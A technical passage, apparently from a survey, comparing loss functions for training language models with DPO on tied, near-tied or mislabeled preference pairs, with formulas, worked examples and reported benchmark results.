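Here ν = 1 gives equal responses a 50% chance of a tie. The denominator is then a perfect square, and the chance of winning is σ(d/2)². The same probabilities result from asking an unbiased judge twice, with the gap d halved, and declaring a tie when the two verdicts differ. The order-swapping test therefore matches Davidson's model if position has no effect.

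| Reward gap | Rao-Kupper: win / tie / loss | Davidson: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 47.5% / 41.5% / 10.9% | 38.7% / 47.0% / 14.3% |
| 2 | 71.1% / 24.6% / 4.3% | 53.4% / 39.3% / 7.2% |
| 4 | 94.8% / 4.6% / 0.6% | 77.6% / 21.0% / 1.4% |

### The tie loss

To use either model in DPO, Chen and colleagues replaced d with the implicit margin m and took the negative logarithm of the probability of whatever the judge reported. For a Rao-Kupper tie, this gives

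$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\log\sigma(m-\alpha) - \log\sigma(-m-\alpha) - \log(\nu^2-1)$$

The last term is constant. The derivative of the other two with respect to m is

$$\frac{dL_{\text{tie}}}{dm} = \sigma(\alpha+m) - \sigma(\alpha-m)$$

This derivative is zero when m is zero and otherwise has the same sign as m. Since training moves against the derivative, a tie label always pulls the margin toward zero. A single DPO label cannot do this, because it pushes the margin in the same direction whatever the margin's value. The table shows the push on the margin of response A over response B, where a plus sign means toward A.

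| Current margin | DPO, A labeled the winner | Rao-Kupper tie | Davidson tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| 0.2 | +0.45 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| 0 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | +0.88 | +0.67 | +0.23 |

Ties also give the margin a finite target. A win alone pushes the margin toward infinity, but one win and one tie on the same pair balance at a margin of about 1.3 in the Rao-Kupper model and 2.2 in the Davidson model.

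A margin of zero means that the ratio of the two responses' probabilities is the same in the policy as in the reference model, so the policy may still be more likely to write one than the other. At the start of a round every margin is zero, so tie labels have no effect until other pairs have moved the policy. If an earlier round taught the policy to prefer long answers and the developer then updated the reference model, new tie labels would preserve that preference instead of removing it.

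### Translation and summarization

Chen and colleagues tested the two losses in 2024. For translation, they trained BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a 7-billion-parameter multilingual model, on the clear and tied pairs that BLEURT had picked from 32 translations of each sentence. Half of the training pairs were therefore ties.

For summarization, the team used Pythia 2.8B and a dataset of Reddit posts for which people had chosen between summaries without scoring them. To find ties, the team trained a model on all the pairs with DPO and took the pair with the smallest implicit margin for each post, about 15% of the total. A small implicit margin can also mean that the model has missed a real difference. To check for this, the team reversed the labels on these pairs and trained again. The win rate against human-written summaries was 60.9% with the reversed labels and 58.6% with the original ones, so reversing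 the labels made little difference.

The table gives each method's best result and the KL divergence from the reference model at which it occurred. Where several runs shared the best score, it gives the lowest divergence among them. It leaves out one translation run that exploited BLEURT.

| Training | Chinese to English, BLEURT | KL | Summaries, win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 61.6 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
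| DPO, clear pairs | 67.1 | 29 | 71.5% | 57 |
| DPO, clear pairs and ties | 66.6 | 18 | 69.5% | 71 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear pairs and ties | 67.1 | 12 | 68.0% | 12 |
| Davidson, clear pairs and ties | 67.1 | 13 | 71.5% | 54 |

Adding ties to ordinary DPO lowered its best scores but usually kept the policy closer to the reference model. With β at 0.7 on Chinese-to-English translation, for example, the KL divergence fell from 44 to 13. The lower divergence is expected, because arbitrary labels on an exact tie average out to an ideal margin of zero.

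The tie-aware losses reached DPO's best translation score with less than half the divergence. On summaries, at a divergence of about 10, the Davidson version won 67.2% of comparisons and DPO on clear pairs won 63.7%. Each win rate comes from 256 summaries and one training run, so the standard error is about three points. The translation result is more convincing because it held over a range of β values.

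The policies also became better at recognizing ties. At β = 0.1, the model trained on clear pairs with ordinary DPO correctly classified 87% of new clear translation pairs but only 33% of new ties. The Rao-Kupper version correctly classified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties. Its implicit margins on ties had a standard deviation of 1.3, a tenth of DPO's.

Tie labels did not reliably prevent reward hacking. BLEURT fails to penalize long, repetitive translations, and the Chinese-to-English run left out of the table, which used only clear pairs and β = 0.1, learned to write them. Its translations were three times as long as the references and had the highest BLEURT score, 67.7, while COMET, a second automatic measure, fell from 77.9 to 70.2. No run with ties did this on Chinese to English. But on French to English, with only about 800 training pairs, the Davidson version at β = 0.5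 wrote translations over four times too long. BLEURT rose from 74.8 to 76.1 and COMET fell from 85.4 to 75.1. The clear pairs still carried BLEURT's bias toward such text, and adding ties could only limit how much of that bias the policy learned.

The tie-aware losses also treat clear pairs differently. A Rao-Kupper win has to exceed the threshold α, so it starts with a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.50. Chen and colleagues never trained these losses on clear pairs alone, so some of the benefit may come from this change rather than from the ties.

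### Ties from GPT-4's scores

*TODO*, short for tie-rank oriented direct preference optimization, includes the missing comparison. Its loss is the Rao-Kupper loss with α = 0.5, which gives two equal responses a 24% chance of a tie. Guo and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, with 0, 10, 20 or 30% of each set tied by GPT-4's scores, and trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on them.

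For Mistral, most of the tie-aware loss's advantage over DPO appeared without any ties. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, the tie-aware loss scored 6.74 and DPO scored 6.46 when every pair was clear. With 30% ties, the scores fell to 6.24 and 6.14. The datasets were all the same size, so each tie replaced a clear pair, and having fewer clear pairs may explain the decline. Llama did best with 20% ties, scoring 6.91 compared with 6.74 without ties.

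The team also compared AI and human ties using Mistral. On UltraFeedback, making 20% of the pairs ties lowered the tie-aware model's accuracy on new clear pairs from 77.2% to 76.4%. On Chatbot Arena data, where people labeled the ties, making 17% of the pairs ties raised accuracy from 76.8% to 78.5%. Accuracy fell on UltraFeedback and rose on Chatbot Arena at all three values of α for which every run finished. This would make sense if human ties were more often real, but the changes are small, and MT-Bench scores rose with both kinds of tie at the setting above.

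Guo and colleagues found little difference between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, but some runs diverged at 0.8 and most did at 1.2. Chen's team used 1.1 without this problem, though with much larger values of β.

### Reward learning with ties

Liu and colleagues studied what happens when people must pick a winner even if they see a tie. They assume that judgments follow the Rao-Kupper model and that people choose at random on ties. A response's share of the labels is then its chance of winning plus half the chance of a tie, and a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these labels underestimates the reward gap between the responses. With the tie parameter ν = 3, a true gap of 2 becomes 1.61 and a gap of 0.2 becomes 0.15. The responses keep their order, and the reduction never exceeds log((1 + ν²)/2ν), or 0.51 here. Forced choices shrink small gaps by a larger proportion than large ones, whereas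 uniform label flips shrink large gaps most.

This suggests a correction that needs no tie labels. During training, the team solved for the true gap implied by the current fitted gap and adjusted the loss by the difference between the two. With ν = 5, the corrected version of Pythia 2.8B won 56% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO when Llama 3 70B judged, and 54% when Qwen2 72B did.

Their experiment with AI-labeled ties is harder to interpret. They trained Pythia 2.8B on mixtures of clear pairs and pairs that Llama or Qwen had labeled as ties, and used the other of these two models to evaluate the results. The tie-aware version's win rate over DPO rose with the share of ties and was highest when every pair was a tie. But if the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, training only on ties produces no gradient and leaves the policy unchanged. The result at 100% ties may therefore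 mean only that the starting model was better than one that DPO had trained on arbitrary labels.

With ties labeled by Llama, the tie-aware version won more than half the comparisons once ties made up over 20% of the data. It did slightly worse with ties labeled by Qwen, and Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen labeled pairs as ties too readily.

### Ties that the judge should not have called

A judge may label two responses a tie because it missed a difference between them, not because they are equally good. For example, if one proof is correct and the other contains a subtle mistake, a judge that overlooks the mistake reports a tie, and the loss then weakens a preference the policy should have. PLC-DPO, which infers ties during training, can similarly mistakenly infer a tie when it has too little evidence.

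With ν = 1, Davidson's loss counts a tie as half a win for each response, so a tie label has the average effect of a random label but gives the policy no arbitrary winner to memorize. However, labeling pairs as ties discards any weak signal in a forced choice. If the judge would have picked the better response 55% of the time, ties on 1,000 pairs would lose the signal from forced labels that included about 100 more correct labels than incorrect ones.

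Bias is a more serious limit, because a biased judge can consistently prefer one of two equally good responses. If length bias adds 1 to the log-odds of picking the longer response, a judge asked in both orders picks the longer one twice in 53% of cases, reverses itself in 39% and picks the shorter one twice in 7%. Recording the reversals as ties leaves a surplus of 46 percentage points for the longer response. A single forced verdict gives the same surplus, 73% against 27%, so the ties remove random error but not the length bias.

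### Ties built to counter a bias

Ties can reduce a bias if developers know from another source that the responses are equal. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) propose adding pairs of equal quality that differ in an irrelevant feature in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. For a simplified policy, they prove that DPO generally learns to rely on such a feature if it is more common in chosen responses or correlated with real quality. Adding ties makes the policy rely on the feature less, while adding more data of the same kind does not.

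For example, if the longer response wins in 60% of pairs whose responses are otherwise equal, the ideal margin for length is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Adding an equal number of ties between long and short responses lowers the longer response's share to 55% and the margin to 0.20.

In a follow-up, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, examined which ties help most. Their tie loss is ordinary DPO averaged over both possible labels:

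$$L = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = \tfrac12\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

The gradient is again zero when the implicit margin is zero, so training on a tied pair has no effect if the policy's margin for it is already zero. The team therefore trained a model on the clear pairs first, then selected the ties with the largest implicit margins under that model.

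They tested this on Llama 3.2 1B with two artificial tasks. In one, the model recommended hotels whose true value depended mainly on price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, such as the building's age, were only correlated with value in the training data. To make a tie, the team copied the better hotel and replaced those seven details. In the other task, the safer response usually had more emojis, and each tie paired that response with a copy that had none. The test data reversed both correlations. With 500 ties, selecting by margin instead of at random raised accuracy from 74.6% to 92.1% in the hotel task and from 59.3% to 68.4% in the emoji task.

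The selection rule depends on the ties being real, which the construction guaranteed here. If an AI judge had labeled the ties, a large implicit margin could also mean that the policy had detected a difference the judge had not, and the rule would select those pairs. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties for natural data. Developers can strip emojis from a response without changing its content, but removing flattery or shortening the response may also change its quality.

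Commenters on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the first of these two papers, discuss using a more careful judge to find the ties. Pairs that look equal after a thorough check may still look different at a glance, so training on them as ties would make the policy rely less on features that only a hasty judge would favor. One commenter concedes that this could not improve the policy beyond what the careful judge can see.

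## Loss functions built to tolerate wrong labels

If the judge outputs only the winner of each pair, a developer can also change how the loss treats each label. Since 2023, researchers have proposed many versions of DPO for data with wrong labels, which differ mainly in how they model the errors. In the formulas below, L(m) = −log σ(m) is the ordinary DPO loss on a label, where m is the implicit margin of the chosen response. L(−m) is the loss on the same pair with its label reversed.

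### One error rate for every label

The simplest model gives every label the same chance ε of being wrong. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two losses in that proportion:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) + \varepsilon\,L(-m)$$

This is a form of label smoothing, which replaces a certain label with a probability. With ε = 0.2, the loss treats the chosen response as having an 80% chance of being better. The target margin for a single label is then finite, at log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, which makes the policy less prone to memorizing the label. At ε = 0.5, the formula becomes the tie loss that Moya and colleagues used.

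Smoothing limits overconfidence but does not undo the errors. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan designed robust DPO, or rDPO, to do that. Their paper, *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At an error rate of 20%, the observed label's loss gets a weight of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and the reversed label's loss gets −0.33. Suppose response A is better and m is its margin. The judge picks A 80% of the time, for a loss of 1.33 L(m) − 0.33 L(−m), and the other response 20% of the time, for a loss of 1.33 L(−m) − 0.33 L(m). In the average, the L(−m) terms are −0.27 and +0.27, which cancel, and the L(m) terms are 1.07 and −0.07, which add up to 1. The average is therefore L(m), the DPO loss on the correct label.

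The correction holds only on average, and each label has more influence than before. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights that the losses put on a pair's gradient. DPO's weight is σ(−m). cDPO subtracts ε from it, and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 at an error rate of 20%. An rDPO label therefore keeps increasing the margin in its own direction, however large the margin already is, even if the label is wrong. At ε = 0.4, a pair with a margin of zero has a weight of 2.5, five times DPO's. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, such labels are pure noise. The guide puts most real error rates between 5 and 20%, lower than the 20 to 40% that Gao and colleagues collected.

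A single error rate also fits near-ties badly. Suppose a developer finds that 20% of a dataset's labels are wrong and sets ε to 0.2. If careless labeling caused the errors, rDPO recovers the true quality gaps. If they are the chance errors of a Bradley-Terry judge, which fall mostly on near-ties, DPO's ideal margins were already right and rDPO distorts them:

| Loss, ε = 0.2 | Gap of 2, 20% random flips | Gap of 0.2, 20% random flips | Gap of 2, chance errors only | Gap of 0.2, chance errors only |
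|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.0 | 0.12 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| cDPO | 0.6 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| rDPO | 2.0 | 0.20 | infinite | 0.34 |

The infinite value arises because an 88% win rate is impossible with 20% random flips, so no finite margin could explain it.

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested rDPO and cDPO on three datasets with two 7-billion-parameter models, using GPT-4 as the judge. With no added errors, rDPO did worse than DPO in all six combinations of dataset and model, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. With 40% of the labels flipped at random, it did better than DPO in all six, by 0.5 to 10.8 points. cDPO was less consistent. For Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, its win rate was 76.3% without added errors, compared with 90.6% for DPO, and 58.9% with 40% of the labels flipped, compared with 82.7% for DPO.

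### A bounded target

Identity preference optimization, or IPO, has no error rate to set. It is the loss with a finite target that Azar and colleagues proposed against overfitting. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, give it as a squared distance, which in terms of the implicit margin is

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\frac{m}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 = \frac{(m-\tfrac12)^2}{\beta^2}$$

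A label pulls the margin toward one half, even when the margin is already larger. If the judge picks response A with probability p, the ideal margin of A is p − ½, so it is 0.05 for a 55% preference and 0.38 for an 88% preference. Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies every ideal margin by 1 − 2ε. Because all the margins shrink by the same factor, a smaller β could restore them, which is not possible with DPO.

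IPO sets the same target for a label on a near-tie as for a label on a clear pair, so it limits the damage from an arbitrary label without detecting that the label is arbitrary. The gradient of the squared distance also has no upper limit, and it is largest for labels that strongly contradict the policy. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, IPO beat DPO in only three of the six combinations with 40% of labels flipped.

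### Giving less weight to labels the policy disputes

DPO gives the most weight to labels that contradict the policy, including many wrong ones. Several methods reduce their influence. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose Dr. DPO, short for distributionally robustifying DPO:

$$L_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

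The average is over the pairs in a batch. Compared with DPO, each pair's gradient has an extra factor proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′). In the paper's example, one pair has a log-likelihood, log σ(m), of −0.1 and a mislabeled pair has −1.0. At β′ = 0.1, the factors are about 2.0 and 0.0, so the mislabeled pair contributes almost nothing to the gradient. At the default of β′ = 1, the factors are about 1.4 and 0.6.

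Wu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on human-labeled dialogues. With 40% of the labels flipped, Dr. DPO's responses beat the dataset's chosen responses 61.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for DPO. Without flips, the figures were 56.7% for Dr. DPO and 54.4% for DPO. Oddly, Dr. DPO did better with flipped labels than without them, which may mean that the results vary a lot between runs.

ROPO, or robust preference optimization, adds a second term to the DPO loss:

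$$L_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\big[L(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

Liang and colleagues used α = 14 in most experiments. The added term, σ(−m), never exceeds 1, so fitting a label that strongly contradicts the policy's preference reduces the loss only slightly. They prove that randomly flipping fewer than 50% of the labels does not change the term's ideal solution. However, under that solution, the policy prefers a response with certainty even if the response deserves to win only 55% of its comparisons. Dr. DPO at its default setting has the same ideal solution, because it too maximizes the average of σ(m).

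The DPO part of the ROPO loss only partly reduces this effect. With α = 14, a 55% preference in the labels becomes a 79% preference in the policy, a margin of 1.3 instead of 0.20. This kind of tolerance is wrong for near-ties because it turns a slight majority of labels into a firm preference.

ROPO also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss between rounds of training. Liang and colleagues show why this filtering is hard on near-ties. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped, and the better response in each of two pairs should win 60% of the time. For the DPO loss to be reliably higher on a flipped label than on a correct one, the policy's preference probabilities must already be within 4 percentage points of their ideal values, or within 2 points if the better response should win 55% of the time.

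They argue that the added term makes flipped labels much easier to detect. In one experiment, 60% of the highest-loss pairs had flipped labels with ROPO, compared with about 34% with DPO. Both losses fall steadily as m rises, so they would rank the pairs of any one policy in the same order. The difference must therefore come from how the two losses had trained the policy.

For each dropped prompt, ROPO samples new responses, pairs them with the original ones, and labels the originals as better. It then keeps the pair with the lowest loss. Labeling the originals as better may be reasonable early in training, but later the policy often produces better responses than its dataset contains.

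With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, the new loss raised Mistral's win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. Dropping pairs raised it to 88.1%, and resampling lowered it to 87.7%. Without added flips, the full method scored 91.1%, almost the same as DPO's 90.6%.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a gentler adjustment called γ-PO. It subtracts a target margin γ_i from each pair's implicit margin m, giving a loss of L(m − γ_i), and sets higher targets for pairs with larger implicit margins. With a target of 1 for every pair, the gradient weight is 0.73 at an implicit margin of 0 and 0.27 at 2. With targets of 0.5 and 1.5, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38. Pairs with implicit margins near 0 therefore lose some influence but can still have more than pairs with large ones.

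Sun and colleagues show that γ-PO resembles label smoothing that is stronger on ambiguous pairs. The approximation they use to show this requires the change in the target to be much smaller than the implicit margin, so it does not cover pairs with margins near zero. They applied γ-PO to SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, γ-PO raised Qwen 2.5 7B's length-adjusted win rate from 34.1% to 39.0%.

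Newer methods refine the same idea. *PORT* (2026) describes Winsorized DPO, which limits the influence of outlying pairs. The paper also proposes weighting individual tokens, because only some tokens in a pair may have problems.

### Inferring whether each label is wrong

Another group of methods treats the correctness of each label as a hidden variable and estimates it during training. Cao and colleagues developed one that later became known as RE-PO. If η is the labeler's reliability, the estimated probability that a label is correct is

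$$w = \frac{\eta\,\sigma(m)}{\eta\,\sigma(m) + (1-\eta)\,\sigma(-m)}$$

The loss is w L(m) + (1 − w) L(−m), and training holds w fixed during each update. The method then moves η toward the average w in the batch. With η = 0.9, w is 0.90 at a margin of zero and falls to 0.55 at a margin of −2.

RE-PO can reduce a disputed label's influence almost to zero but cannot reverse it, because the net push toward the labeled winner, w − σ(m), is always positive if η is above one half. The formula does not support Cao and colleagues' claim that the loss reverses the direction of training for a label that looks wrong.

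The method improved DPO, IPO and two other losses on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. With DPO and Mistral 7B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. Much of the gain depended on starting η at 0.9, since 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 all gave about 31%.

Flipping-aware DPO, or FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability ε_x for each pair. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

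Xu and colleagues predict ε_x with a small logistic model, the flip model. Its inputs are the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, of their probabilities under the policy and of their implicit rewards. After warming up the flip model, they alternate between training the policy and training the flip model.

FA-DPO and RE-PO have the same gradient for the same error rate, so they differ only in how they estimate that rate. FA-DPO's estimate can exceed one half, which reverses the update. At exactly one half, the update is zero. The table compares the gradient weights of the main losses, using an error rate of 20% in the formulas that include one. The Dr. DPO weights are for a batch in which σ(m) averages one half.

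| Loss | Margin 2 | Margin 0 | Margin −2 | Margin −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| cDPO | −0.08 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| rDPO | 0.45 | 0.83 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| RE-PO and FA-DPO | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The losses in the last three rows all give the most weight to pairs with a margin of zero. They protect the policy from labels that strongly contradict its current margins, but not from arbitrary labels on pairs whose margin is still zero, which includes every pair at the start of a round.

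FA-DPO did very well against label errors that its flip model could predict. Xu and colleagues flipped the pairs that a randomly initialized logistic model rated most likely to be wrong. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped this way, Pythia 1B's implicit rewards ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO. But they had first removed pairs with close scores, cutting the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400, so the experiment contains few near-ties. On the full dataset with no added flips, FA-DPO's win rate was 66.9% and DPO's was 67.0%.

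### PLC-DPO step by step

PLC-DPO (posterior label correction), by Cho and colleagues, allows a label to be a tie, in the broad sense described earlier, as well as clean or flipped. Each training step has four parts.

The method first standardizes the implicit margin m, because the typical size of a margin changes during training. It keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation s of recent margins and computes z = (m − μ)/s.

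It then turns z into three weights that sum to one:

$$q_{\text{clean}} \propto a_c\, e^{z/\tau_d}, \qquad q_{\text{flip}} \propto a_f\, e^{-z/\tau_d}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto a_t\, e^{-|z|/\tau_t}$$

The constants a_c, a_f and a_t are starting weights for the clean, flip and tie states. The default values of τ_d and τ_t are 0.55 and 1.15. With equal starting weights, a pair one standard deviation above the mean would get 91% clean, 2% flip and 6% tie. A pair one standard deviation below the mean would get 2% clean, 91% flip and 6% tie, and a pair at the mean would get one third for each.

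The weights combine three losses:

$$L_{\text{PLC}} = q_{\text{clean}}\,L(m) + q_{\text{flip}}\,L(-m) + q_{\text{tie}}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

The last one pulls the margin toward zero, like the earlier tie losses.

The method mixes this loss with ordinary DPO. It uses DPO alone for the first 7% of training. After that, the corrected loss's share of the mix is γC, where γ rises to 0.85 and C measures how far the largest of the three weights exceeds one third. A pair with equal weights therefore gets plain DPO. Once γ reaches 0.85, a pair that is certainly flipped gets 15% of the forward loss and 85% of the reversed loss, a combination that pulls its margin toward −1.7.

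### How well PLC-DPO works

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with DPO in 57 settings, each a combination of a dataset, a model and a benchmark. PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons on average, and the next-best method won 55.5%. The settings are not independent, because they come from only ten trained policies per method. The results also depend heavily on the dataset:

| Training data | Settings | PLC-DPO | ROPO | RE-PO | Dr. DPO | γ-PO |
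|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7% | 59.6% | 48.0% | 50.2% | 49.6% |
| HH-Golden | 15 | 74.3% | 39.0% | 50.4% | 52.7% | 51.2% |
| Nectar | 14 | 50.6% | 34.6% | 49.9% | 48.5% | 48.7% |
| ORPO-mix | 7 | 50.2% | 48.9% | 48.8% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| All | 57 | 60.5% | 46.7% | 49.2% | 50.3% | 49.7% |

On Nectar and ORPO-mix, which Cho and colleagues describe as comparatively clean, PLC-DPO did no better than DPO. They call the second-place method rDPO but cite work by Park and colleagues on controlling length in DPO, so it may not be the unbiased correction described above. Sun and colleagues also use the name rDPO, but the formula they give is cDPO's.

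PLC-DPO's advantage was clearer when the team flipped 30% of the labels at random. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on these labels with PLC-DPO beat one trained with DPO on the unflipped labels in 61.9% of comparisons on Vicuna, a set of 80 prompts. ROPO won 56.9%, and the other four methods won between 27% and 39%.

In another test, the team replaced 30% of UltraFeedback with pairs whose responses had equal scores and picked the preferred response in each at random. PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same data, up from 58.3% without the added ties. RE-PO won 51.6%.

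The tie state probably contributed little to this. Cho and colleagues tested a PLC-DPO model trained on the original data and found that the added ties had an average flip weight of 0.19, compared with 0.13 for other pairs. The added ties' tie weight was only slightly higher than that of other pairs, at 0.094 against 0.084. Standardization helps explain why, because if the average margin is 1 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of zero has a standardized margin of −1 and looks like a flip. Treating an arbitrary label as a partial flip still helps, because the forward and reversed losses partly cancel.

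The ablations agree with this explanation. The figures are average win rates against DPO on four benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full PLC-DPO | 59.0% |
| No tie state | 57.6% |
| No running standardization | 57.5% |
| Less weight on uncertain pairs, no correction | 53.4% |
| No flip state | 51.6% |
| No warm-up or confidence gate | 48.9% |

Removing the flip state lowered performance by 7.4 points. Removing the tie state lowered it by 1.4 points, which is within the variation Cho and colleagues saw between training runs of a larger model. They chose the four benchmarks because the full method showed the clearest trend on them. On two other benchmarks, the same model lost to DPO, with win rates of 42.5% and 45.8%.

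### Which losses suit near-ties

When two responses are nearly tied, a good loss should prevent one arbitrary label from creating a strong preference but let many labels add up to a weak one. Among the simpler methods, IPO comes closest to this because its target is bounded and its ideal margin is proportional to the judge's true preference. cDPO also bounds the target, but it shrinks clear preferences as well. rDPO is suited to careless errors that are equally common on all pairs, while Dr. DPO and ROPO are suited to clear pairs with reversed labels.

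FA-DPO can in principle learn that errors depend on the quality gap, since it takes the size of the implicit margin as an input. But labels on ties contain little information about the error rate. When two responses are equally good, each wins half the time whether the judge flips 0% or 40% of its labels. For the same reason, Cao and colleagues' proof that their method recovers the true reliability requires that some pairs are not exact ties. On a dataset of exact ties with a well-calibrated policy, the estimate of η would stay at its initial value.

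*Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) models errors in scores instead of flipped labels. Its method rates segments of each response from 0 to 4. During training, it lowers the preferred response's segment scores and raises the rejected one's by a random amount of up to 1. Errors of this size matter most when the original scores are close, so this noise model is more realistic for near-ties than a fixed flip rate. But the method needs a score for every segment, not just a record of which response was preferred.

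### When the policy confirms its own mistakes

Dr. DPO, ROPO, γ-PO, RE-PO and PLC-DPO all use the policy's implicit margin as evidence about the labels, and FA-DPO does so in part. If the policy has learned something false, correct labels look like errors, so the method reduces their influence or reverses them, and the policy becomes more confident in its mistake.

A biased judge can start this process, and losses that tolerate random errors can then strengthen the systematic bias. In the earlier example, the judge chose the response with its preferred feature in 73% of near-ties. The other 27% of labels are the only evidence against the bias, but these methods treat them as noise. The ideal margin for the feature is 1.0 under DPO and 3.2 under ROPO, and it has no upper limit under Dr. DPO. Even rDPO, which does not use the policy's margin as evidence, doubles DPO's margin to 2.0 at ε = 0.2.

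FA-DPO's flip model also cannot learn that labels tend to wrongly favor the longer response, because its input includes the size of the length difference but not which response is longer. It can still learn that errors are more common when the lengths differ greatly.

Cho and colleagues built safeguards into PLC-DPO. The reference model stays frozen, and the policy cannot lower its loss by changing the three weights within an update. The warm-up and confidence gate delay corrections until the margins are more informative, and the first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction. With 20% of labels flipped at random, extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training hardly changed how well the flip weight identified the flipped pairs. It scored 0.73 both times, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

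Detection was much worse when the team flipped labels on hard pairs instead of random ones. With 5% of labels flipped, the average flip weight was 0.07 for the flipped pairs and 0.28 for the untouched pairs, so the method treated the wrong labels as more reliable than the rest. The detection score was 0.29, well below chance, and reached only 0.59 with 30% of labels flipped.

The team checked the flip weights against a separate reward model, whose rankings contradicted 22.9% of the labels in UltraFeedback. The weights predicted these contradictions fairly well, with a score of 0.78. But the same reward model also judged the 57 settings, so reversing the labels it contradicted would raise PLC-DPO's win rate even where the reward model was wrong. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge instead, PLC-DPO's win rate on Vicuna for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 76.9% to 61.3%. On 200 prompts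 from AlpacaEval 2.0, also judged by Claude, the win rates were 56.8% for PLC-DPO and 56.5% for ROPO.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may mislead when the policy and the reference model share systematic errors. For example, if both favor flattering answers equally, the margin is zero and doesn't reveal the bias. Shared errors are likely in iterative training, where each round's reference model has already learned from the judge's earlier labels.

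Most experiments on these losses flip labels at random and score the results with a reward model or another AI judge, so they provide little evidence about bias. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) includes a more relevant test that flips labels according to response length to create a preference for shorter answers. With at least 20% of the labels flipped, Dr. DPO ranked responses less accurately than ordinary DPO.

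## Measuring the judge's confidence and weighting pairs by it

Most of the losses above use the policy's own implicit margin to decide which labels to trust, so they can reinforce the policy's mistakes. The judge's confidence is a separate source of evidence. If the judge's confidence was 95% in one verdict and 55% in another, a developer can give the first more weight in training. This helps only if confident verdicts are more often right.

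### Sources of confidence

| Signal | Cost per pair | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | One call, with access to token probabilities | Hesitation within one judgment |
| Agreement across both orders | Two calls | Position bias and some random error |
| Repeated sampling | One call per vote | Random error that varies between attempts |
| Panel of different judges | One call per judge | Errors and biases that the judges do not share |
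| Probe on internal activations | Two calls to an open model, plus human labels to fit the probe | Wrong verdicts where the activations still predict the human choice |

A judge usually gives its verdict as one token, such as "A" or "B". It computes a probability for each before it answers, and rescaling the two to sum to one gives its confidence. These probabilities are often too extreme. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares them with actual outcomes on 490 pairs. When the judge gave A a probability below 0.2, that probability averaged 0.03, but A won 31% of those pairs. Across the whole range, the average error was 0.27. Asking the judge to state a probability instead reduced the error to 0.12, but the stated values were still inaccurate in some ranges. Those between 0.6 and 0.8 averaged 0.69, but A won only 46% of those pairs.

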